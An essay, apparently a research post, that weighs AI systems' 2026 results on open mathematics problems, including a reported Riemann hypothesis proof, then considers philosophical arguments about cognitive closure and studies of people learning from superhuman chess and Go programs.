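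Three hours of a model's time is a lot of thinking by human standards. Twenty million tokens is about 15 million words, which would take a person working full-time about ten months to say aloud, and one million tokens would take two weeks. But mathematicians had collectively spent far longer than ten months on the better-known problems, so the model succeeded with less effort than people had already put in.

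A budget of 20 million tokens is much too small for a blind search. Suppose a proof depends on 20 correct choices in a row, with ten plausible options each time. There are then 10²⁰ possible routes. If exploring each one takes 10,000 tokens, the budget covers only 2,000 of them. A model that succeeds on this budget must be very good at selecting the options worth exploring, which is a large part of what makes a good mathematician.

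The three-hour figure leaves out training the model and, more importantly, failed attempts. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing time per result. By OpenAI's count, only 63% of the 372 are full solutions, which lowers the success rate to about 6%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

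The average is also a poor guide to the hardest case, the quasi-Riemann result. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours. So extra search may have mattered most for the deepest result.

OpenAI said the tokens needed for the August solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) takes this as the cost per problem and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

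A fixed test avoids this difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, based on interest and difficulty. They gave five AI models $300 per problem and no human help, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four solved none. Stronger models have come out since, but the result suggests that the announced solutions are a favourable sample of what the models could do at the time.

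As in Brown and colleagues' experiments, the 3,600 or so problems that yielded nothing in October may be far harder for the model than its average success rate suggests. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of its proofs, so outsiders can't tell whether ten more attempts at each unsolved problem would solve another five or another thousand.

### Familiar tools in unfamiliar combinations

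Mathematicians who read the October papers mostly found new combinations of known techniques. The quasi-Riemann paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Even so, Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered the result "complete science fiction".

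Roman Sauer, who also contributed to that collection, recognised a favourite trick from his own work in the OpenAI model's solutions to two problems. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer says the two problems "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative", although he had known their central tool for years.

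Similarly, most people who worked on the unit distance problem had tried to prove the conjecture, so few were looking for a counterexample. The disproof also relied on number theory that few of them knew. A specialist who knew that number theory and suspected the conjecture was false might have found the disproof much earlier.

One of the October papers concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the same question for whole numbers in 1970. The obvious next step was to find a suitable way to define whole numbers in terms of fractions, but nobody could. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof gets around this obstacle by doing without such a definition, and it relies on two other new results from the same release.

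The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, tried to measure how widely such proofs range across mathematics. With Claude's help, he divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers. He then took five proofs written in Lean and assigned each file to a field based on the names of the file and the results in it. AI produced two of the proofs (Navier–Stokes and Riemann), and people produced the other three, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann proof had the widest range, with steps in 12 fields. It also had the most links between fields. When one of its steps used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time.

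This is suggestive but weak evidence. Zador says he isn't a mathematician and that software produced the whole map automatically. Five proofs is a small sample, and two of them were sorted more roughly than the rest. The first version of the Riemann proof was also enormously long, and a longer proof has more chances to touch on other fields. Anthropic researchers have since published a much shorter version, so someone could repeat the analysis to see whether it still draws on the 12 fields.

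Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining far more positions than any person could. The comparison fits the October results poorly, because Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, while a model with 20 million tokens can try perhaps a few thousand serious approaches.

Breadth is better understood as a kind of ability, and one that is hard to replace by adding more researchers. Suppose mathematics has 1,000 specialities and 50,000 researchers, who each know five of them. There are about 500,000 pairs of specialities, and each researcher covers ten, so together they could just about cover every pair if no two researchers covered the same one. But there are 166 million sets of three, and the same researchers could cover at most 0.3% of those. Practically nobody knows all the parts of a proof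 that joins 12 fields.

Researchers can collaborate, and three specialists together know 15 specialities. But one of them first has to suspect that the others' work is relevant. Persi Diaconis took 20 years to find the Soviet mathematician who could help him. A model trained on the literature of every field doesn't need to find such a person. Thousands of copies would all have this advantage, while thousands of extra specialists would gain it only slowly.

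### Are models just good at finding counterexamples?

If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, that would suggest that they came from more search rather than better ideas. A counterexample is sometimes a single object that a computer can check in seconds. For the Jacobian conjecture, a program can confirm that a map changes volumes by a constant factor and sends two different inputs to the same output, which means the map has no inverse. When checking is this fast and reliable, a system with little insight can still succeed by testing many guesses.

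In August, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding a counterexample. He named the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, non-sofic groups and the triangle-colouring problem. He added that models could also prove difficult statements, and that it isn't obvious what counts as a counterexample.

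His example is Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Its negation is that for every number N, some larger odd number isn't such a sum. Vinogradov showed that this fails for some N, so in a purely logical sense he found a counterexample to the negation. Nobody would describe his theorem that way, because all the difficulty lies in proving something about every large odd number. Some of the August results raise the same problem. After writing down a group, a mathematician still has to prove that no finite permutations approximate it, which can't be done by checking candidates one by one.

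By December the pattern had disappeared. In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade. Counterexamples also made up about a fifth of the October release (78 of 372 results).

Both observations can be right. If a quarter of all solutions were counterexamples, four chosen at random would all be counterexamples only about once in 256 times. Gowers chose his four for their fame, so they aren't a random sample. Still, early models may well have been better at refuting conjectures than at proving them. People also tend to believe famous conjectures and spend their time trying to prove them, which leaves counterexamples to be found. Later models have produced many proofs, so finding counterexamples can't explain most of what AI has achieved since.

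In August, Gowers also argued that if models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. That flood came eight weeks later, so he could no longer cite its absence as evidence that models weren't better at everything. It didn't show that they were, though, since OpenAI's model still failed to solve about nine in ten of the problems.

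### Who found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

Alpöge describes the Riemann proof as a collaboration in which he chose the direction and Claude supplied much of what made it work. He had planned since his student days to spend decades on the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. But if it vanishes at each point with multiplicity 10, meaning that its first nine derivatives are also zero there, it can have at most 100 such points. High multiplicity gives a much tighter limit on the number of points. However, whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so it was unclear what multiplicity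 could mean for them.

Alpöge recognised part of the answer in one of OpenAI's papers. He saw its argument about *Siegel zeros* (hypothetical exceptions to a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis) as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. His timeline begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. He then combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, one of them new, and found the right setting for extending them.

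From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His main example concerns *theta lifts*, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain can serve as one unit of multiplicity. To handle primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of similar moments.

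Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. Alpöge saw a connection between an OpenAI paper and a method from another part of number theory, which is the sort of judgement people usually call taste. Claude took an operation that number theorists already knew and used it on a scale they apparently hadn't thought of. Neither contribution looks like trying every possibility. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof needed, so he probably couldn't have finished it alone.

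His account deserves some caution because he works for Anthropic, Claude compiled the timeline, and he warns that he is only paraphrasing Claude's summary where he isn't an expert. He hasn't published the conversations, so nobody else can check who suggested what. Since September, Epoch AI's list of open problems has had a separate label for cases like this, in which people direct an AI step by step but would probably have failed without it. Epoch AI suggests counting these cases as AI solutions when an analysis has only two categories.

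The proof looked like brute force to many people. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein compiled all of it at the University of Waterloo, and two separate checking programs accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, so more than 99% of the original length was unnecessary.

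Several news reports also said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long. That number comes from a joking footnote in which Alpöge says he "amused" himself by generating a text of that size. The text's first theorem begins by explaining that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Alpöge has not released a written proof. The closest so far is Rubinstein's guide for the zeta function, which was 265 pages long on 22 November and still left thirteen steps unproved. Whether people can absorb such a proof is a separate question from how Alpöge and Claude found it.

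### The rival proof and the forecasts

A human proof may already exist. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil released a draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026), where Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI". Masullo claims to prove the same generalised version of the hypothesis in 940 pages and says the draft reflects 12 years of effort, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been examining it for months, and Vakil reported that it was looking good so far.

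Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). IANS (2026) reported that Vakil thought Masullo would have to resolve these problems before anyone could accept the proof. On 23 November, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted Conrad as saying the manuscript was "undergoing major revision". If the revised proof works, the Riemann hypothesis will be another case of multiple discovery, and one able person will have done in 12 years what Alpöge and Claude did in about six weeks. If it fails, we will learn little, because most attempts at the problem have failed.

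Earlier predictions by Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, help show what was surprising about the proof. In March he said a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, after the quasi-Riemann result, he called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. But he thought the full hypothesis was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might solve it by 2050. Alpöge announced the proof about five weeks later.

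Tao was wrong about the date by more than two decades, but he may have been right about the kind of idea. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed a new connection but no new type of mathematics. He was also right that people and AI would produce the proof together. He apparently thought that finding such a deep connection would take much longer or require a much better AI than those that existed.

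### Untried or out of reach?

A problem can stay open for decades because it is extremely hard or because few people tried the right approach, so an AI solution doesn't show that people couldn't have found the ideas. A problem can also be listed as open after someone has solved it. On Thomas Bloom's online list of Erdős's problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), people had solved some of them years earlier.

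Even the quasi-Riemann result may have had few people trying to prove it. According to Leech and colleagues, the number theorist Frank Calegari described it as an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis itself is a better candidate for an idea that ordinary researchers could not reach, because so many able people had worked on it for so long. But they didn't have the October papers to build on, and Alpöge began his successful attempt the day those papers came out.

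Better evidence would come from able people who know the necessary tools, look in the right direction and still fail. A lab could test for this before publishing its next batch of proofs. It could tell one group of specialists only that a problem now has a solution, another group whether the conjecture is true or false, and a third which fields the proof combines. If the second group solved a problem like unit distance within a few months, the idea had been within reach and people had been looking in the wrong direction. If even the third group made no progress after several years on a problem that a model solved in an afternoon, the model would have an ability that its knowledge of more fields doesn't explain.

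The lab could run the same test on its older models, which would be quicker and cheaper. It could give a model that failed on a problem 10,000 more attempts, then give it the same hints. If the extra attempts were enough, the newer model had mainly saved time. If the older model succeeded only with a hint, it could carry out the proof but was very unlikely to find the approach without help. If it failed with every hint short of the full proof, extra copies would be a poor substitute for a better model on that problem.

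## Are there ideas that human minds cannot form?

Some philosophers claim that human minds cannot form the concepts needed to understand certain truths, a limit they call cognitive closure. If they are right about some problem, neither hiring more people nor choosing abler ones would help. Failing to find a proof for years would not establish such a limit, even if an AI model had found the proof and the specialists looking for it had every hint. They might still reach the idea with another century or a better notation.

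### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it, as electrons are real though monkeys presumably can't form the concept of one.

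McGinn gives the example of a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure and wonder why, but it would never find the answer, because it couldn't form the concept of a molecule.

He thinks people are in the same position about how the brain produces consciousness. His argument has five steps:

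1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness.
2. People can't find P by introspection, which reveals their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain.
3. People can't find P by observing the brain, because the senses present things laid out in space, and no spatial property would make it intelligible that a brain is conscious.
4. People can't infer P from what they observe in the brain, because explaining physical observations never requires anything but physical concepts.
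5. People have no other way to form the concept of P, so they are closed to it.

Step 1 rests on a comparison between consciousness and life. Life arose from inorganic matter, so there must be a natural explanation of how, whether or not anyone can find it. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that the question about consciousness is well posed. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, suggest that the question may be like asking how an eternal soul enters a body, in which case it has no answer.

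Step 2 is the most secure, since nobody learns about neurons by introspection. McGinn adds that a complete theory of consciousness would have to explain what bats experience when they find their way by echo. People can't form a concept of that experience, so they couldn't understand the complete theory. But this extra argument doesn't show that people couldn't understand a theory that covers only human experience.

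McGinn supports step 3 mostly by challenging readers to imagine something they could perceive in a brain that would remove the mystery, and he predicts that they will fail. Most people probably do fail, but that is weak evidence about what later scientists will be able to think of. In *What Can We Understand?*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) recalls that in 1927 Bertrand Russell said chemical laws couldn't at present be reduced to physical ones. Russell was right about the physics of his day, but quantum theory soon changed physics so radically that scientists could unify it with chemistry.

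The argument depends mostly on step 4. McGinn holds that people usually form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe. For example, they get the idea of a molecule by imagining a much smaller object of a familiar kind. He thinks even a freer kind of inference would fail, because we don't need consciousness to explain anything we observe in the brain. But scientists who study consciousness record what happens in people's brains and also ask them what they are experiencing, so the facts to explain already include both brain activity and experience. McGinn examines introspection and observation separately, and doesn't show that an inference from the two together must fail.

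Step 5 conflicts with something McGinn says later in the paper. To describe a mind that might solve the problem, he points out that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. A mind that thought about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers might therefore escape closure. But people can already think this way about numbers, so he needs a further argument that they could never think this way about the brain.

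McGinn's point about mathematics applies especially to deep ideas about algorithms, because these ideas are mathematical. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that any of them are impossible for humans to form.

He also does not think that greater intelligence would solve the problem of consciousness. In a note, he says that our descendants would still be stumped, no matter how large their frontal lobes, if they formed their concepts through perception and introspection. On his view, only a mind that forms concepts differently could find the answer.

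### Mysteries and animal minds

Chomsky's claim is more general than McGinn's. Since the 1970s he has distinguished *problems*, which fall within human cognitive capacities, from *mysteries*, which don't. He considers it a truism that any biological organism has such limits.

Chomsky (2014), *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that the structure that makes an ability possible also limits it. For example, the genes that let people grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings. Something similar has to be true of the ability to form theories. Any set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses, so a mind with no preference among them would never settle on one. People can settle on one because they consider only a limited range, which Chomsky, borrowing from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, calls "admissible hypotheses". The right theory of something may lie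 outside that range.

Chomsky allows that an excluded hypothesis may be completely inaccessible to people or just too remote for them to reach in practice. More attempts could help people reach a remote hypothesis but not an inaccessible one, and his argument doesn't show which kind they face.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, used the term *epistemic boundedness* for the idea that the mind's structure limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. According to Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, Fodor thought that any finite cognitive system must have such limits and that a mind without them made no sense. His claim would apply to every AI system, although an AI's limits might differ from ours.

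Comparisons with animals illustrate these claims. McGinn notes that armadillos can't do elementary arithmetic. Chomsky says no amount of training would teach a rat to run a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers. A rat might memorise the turns in one short maze, but it wouldn't know where to turn in a longer one. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* that some concepts essential to physics may be as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. Since people are animals too, it would be surprising if evolution had stopped at exactly the point where a mind can grasp everything.

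This is the best argument for closure, because it starts from the limits of real minds. But people may differ from other animals in an important way. Boudry and colleagues compare animal minds to adding machines, which can only add, and human minds to general-purpose computers. A computer also has a fixed structure, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. So a mind's structure can limit it without putting any particular idea out of reach. Vlerick makes the same point in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (2017), warning that people often wrongly infer closure from the fact that biology constrains science.

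The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that anyone who states a question people supposedly can't answer has already begun to investigate it. His objection works well against confident claims about a particular problem. Colin McGinn, for example, would have to know quite a lot about consciousness to be sure that nobody will ever explain it. But understanding a question is much easier than answering it. A ten-year-old can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but very few adults can follow Wiles's proof.

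Dennett's objection also doesn't apply to questions that nobody can ask. Chomsky thinks the mind's structure limits which questions people can ask too, so a different kind of mind might see that people are asking the wrong ones. If such unaskable questions exist, nobody could give an example, so our failure to find one isn't evidence either way.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, meaning they can eventually understand anything that any mind could.

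Deutsch argues that minds can differ in speed and memory, but not in what they could understand with enough of both. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions and enough time and tape. He modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so, as Bostrom noted, a person with enough paper and time could do the same. If a computer could simulate another mind, a person could therefore work through everything that mind does, one step at a time. A person could certainly do this for an AI model that runs on ordinary chips.

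The argument does rule out one kind of limit. No thought that an AI has can depend on a basic operation that people are unable to perform. But "enough time" can be an absurdly long time. An AI language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. Take a fairly small model with 10 billion parameters, and suppose that a person could do one operation every ten seconds without ever stopping:

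| Who does the arithmetic | One token | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 6,300 years | 127 billion years |
| 8 billion people, perfectly coordinated | 25 seconds | 16 years |

One of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 took 20 million tokens, by the upper estimate. If everyone on Earth did nothing else, they could reproduce that much work by a small model in 16 years, an extreme case of many people making up for how slowly each one works. The leading models are probably far larger, so reproducing their work would take longer.

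After the 16 years, people would have a proof, but the calculation alone would have taught them nothing about it, because each person would have multiplied and added numbers without knowing what they were for. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his *Chinese room*, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Some philosophers reply that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. If they are right, something in the worldwide calculation might understand the proof, but it wouldn't be any of the people.

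The people in this example also need a copy of the model's parameters, because without them they would have no program to run. Fodor accepted that a small set of basic operations is enough to build a computation of any complexity, but he objected that this doesn't mean any learning process could build it from experience. People could try every possible program in turn, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are just 1,000 bits long. So the theory of computation shows that people could carry out the steps of any idea, but it gives almost no indication of how likely they are to find it.

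Deutsch thinks that people guess at explanations and criticise the guesses, rather than searching blindly, and that this process can improve their knowledge without limit. That may well be true, but his conclusion then depends on how good people are at guessing, which the theory of computation doesn't cover. Progress could also continue forever without reaching every idea, just as a list of even numbers can go on forever without including an odd one.

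### Using a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of closure. People are *representationally closed* to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically closed* to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. McGinn concludes that people could never produce the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that the subject baffles them, and people can have a theory that still baffles them.

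The *tesseract*, or four-dimensional cube, shows the difference between picturing an object and reasoning about it. Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, but its edges are easy to count. A square has 4 corners, a cube has 8, and a tesseract has 16, because each new dimension doubles the number. Four edges meet at every corner of a tesseract, and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

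Isaac Newton thought it absurd that one object could affect another without anything passing between them, and he never found an explanation of gravity that satisfied him. His equations worked anyway. Chomsky thinks scientists then gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible, settled for intelligible theories about it, and forgot that this was a defeat. Vlerick and Boudry count such cases as successes, because a theory can be true and useful even if it never feels right. They agree with Chomsky about what scientists can do, but disagree with him about how much is missing when nobody can make intuitive sense of what a theory describes.

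People can use an idea without having found it or understanding it. Newton found and used the law of gravitation without understanding gravity by his own standard. Satellite navigation relies on general relativity, which most of its users could not have found and cannot explain. With an algorithm, being able to use it is often enough, since a programmer can run it without knowing why it works.

Vlerick and Boudry treat intuitive grasp as irrelevant to whether scientists can have a true theory. That is logically right, but a poor grasp can make the next idea harder to find. Boudry and colleagues describe how experts in quantum mechanics often know what sort of result to expect before they calculate it, and notice when an answer looks wrong. Beginners have to trust the mathematics at every step. If a subject were so strange that everyone remained a beginner, people could still check proposed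 results, but they would waste far more time on bad ones. Psychological closure could therefore put an idea out of reach in practice, though not in principle.

Intuitions may also change. Boudry and colleagues point out that the ideas of a moving Earth and deadly microscopic organisms once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. Physicists who work on general relativity for years develop a feel for curved space-time.

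### What a larger community adds

Adding more people who cannot form an idea doesn't help by itself, but whether someone can form an idea depends on their tools and training as well as their brain. A larger community can afford more specialists and more expensive instruments, and has more people who might invent a useful notation.

Memory is the simplest limit that tools remove. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication still can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but they can do it on paper without being any smarter. *The Galilean Challenge* distinguishes failing at this kind of mental calculation from lacking arithmetical knowledge.

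Notation can compress an idea as well as record it. Suppose an idea has 21 parts, and a person can keep only about seven unfamiliar items in mind at once, a limit that the psychologist George Miller made famous. If each symbol stands for three parts, the whole idea fits into seven symbols. But the 21 parts form 210 pairs, and only 21 of those pairs lie within a group of three. If the interactions in the other 189 pairs matter too, and the seven symbols can't express them, the notation hides what the person needs to see. Tools, like additional researchers, are therefore most useful for ideas that divide neatly into parts.

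Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time, because humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. Human brains have barely changed since then, but people came to understand curved space-time by using mathematics, instruments and the accumulated work of many others.

The story is good evidence that we shouldn't judge what people can learn by what they evolved to do. It is much weaker evidence that human minds can form every idea, because it includes only an obstacle that people overcame, and we can't list the ones they never will. It also doesn't show how much this success depended on exceptional individuals such as Einstein.

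From such cases, Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims human minds can never form some ideas must show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could show that, but it would be just as hard to prove that some combination will always be enough, and they accept that they can't rule out permanent limits. They think research is more likely to slow down gradually than to stop suddenly.

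### Can a group hold an explanation that no member holds?

Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. Dennett calls this *distributed comprehension* and thinks it is a prejudice to suppose that only individuals can understand things.

One way to test the claim is to ask the group questions. A group that has an explanation should be able to say why each part is needed, what would follow if one part were different, and how to fix a mistake. Physicists pass this test for the Higgs boson. Each of the two main papers that announced the discovery in 2012 had nearly 3,000 authors, and for any question about the magnets, the software or the statistics, somebody knew the answer. Many of the physicists also knew roughly how the parts fit together. At least one member of the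 group could understand each concept in the explanation, but there was too much detail for one person to know it all.

An explanation can be too long for one person to read even if every sentence in it is easy. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. An explanation of 10 billion words would be too long for that reader, but four such readers could just finish it by dividing it up.

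When an explanation is spread across many people, they can believe it is complete when it isn't. This happened with the classification of the *finite simple groups*, the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, and many mathematicians believed this for part of the next two decades, but one large case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed that case in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages.

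A group can also find and use a solution that none of its members has in mind. Some ants lay scent trails and prefer to follow stronger ones. Ants on the shorter of two routes return sooner, so its trail builds up faster, and soon most of the colony is using it, though no ant has compared the two routes. The colony would still fail the test for holding an explanation, because nothing in it can explain why the route is better or predict what would happen if the distances changed.

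People in a group talk to one another, so they can do much more than ants. But to answer questions about an explanation, somebody has to understand each part, and somebody has to see how the parts are connected. A group can therefore plausibly understand an explanation too large for any one member. There is much less reason to think it can understand one that depends on a single concept no member can form. The group might still reach the right answer by calculation or experiment, as in the example of everyone on Earth running an AI model by hand.

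### Absolute and practical limits

Some limits on what minds can do would remain even with unlimited time and memory. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The theorem applies equally to people and AI systems, so it isn't an example of an idea that only a smarter mind could reach. It also rules out only a general method, so a person or an AI system may still solve a particular equation.

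McGinn's argument would establish an absolute limit for human minds if it worked, but it has gaps and doesn't apply to mathematics. Chomsky and Fodor give good reasons to think that the human mind favours some ideas over others, but these don't show whether other ideas are impossible for people to form or just very unlikely to occur to them. The comparison with animals leaves the same two possibilities open. Deutsch's argument makes absolute limits less likely, at least for ideas that a computer could work out, but it doesn't reduce the limits set by time, memory and the ability to search.

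Nobody has given a convincing example of a deep idea about algorithms that human minds cannot form at all, or a good argument that one exists. But for a laboratory that can make a billion attempts, a chance of one in 10³⁰¹ is in practice no better than zero. For the laboratory, the important question is whether a different notation or a stronger researcher, human or AI, would raise that chance enough to make the idea worth looking for.

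## Can people understand what a stronger mind has found?

If people learn to use an idea that a stronger mind found, then cognitive closure didn't keep them from finding it themselves. The clearest cases come from board games, where programs have played better than any human for years and researchers can measure what people learn from the programs.

### Teaching grandmasters new chess ideas

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

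AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers, and Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had searched and rejected, and looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They favoured directions that involved few of the numbers, and used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves.

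Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

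Each grandmaster tried puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
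| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample is tiny. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, luck alone would produce at least eight rises in ten changes about one time in 18. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think players this good look for strange moves anyway, but they call the result only a proof of concept.

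In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that a few moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them like this. Mathematicians reacted similarly to OpenAI's October proofs.

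Other ideas may be harder to teach, since the first filter discarded anything a weaker program couldn't learn from examples. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster strength. Its early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

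### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from stronger programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs appeared over the next year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one such program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, scoring each by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's choice.

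The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. It rose after move 20 as well, when 99% of games had already left every known sequence.

Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment suggests they did. According to *Computers and chess masters*, players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

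People still learned only part of what the programs could do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 1,600. Some of this gap comes from the programs' ability to calculate many moves ahead, which nobody can acquire by studying their games.

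Professional Go players stayed at about the same level for 66 years, then improved soon after they saw better play. They were able to learn improvements that they hadn't found in decades of full-time study.

### Easy to learn but hard to find

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) directly tested how learning a strategy differs from finding one. They asked people to choose a route of ten moves through a network in which each link won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses in order to reach links worth 400 points each. Participants were grouped into five successive generations of eight, and everyone after the first generation could learn by watching an earlier player.

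In the 15 groups that contained only people, one of 600 participants discovered the strategy. In another 15 groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had found it in under five minutes of training. People in all 15 of these groups learned it from the programs, and in nine of them people were still using it in the last generation. Between 30% and 50% of the participants in each later generation could also describe the strategy in words.

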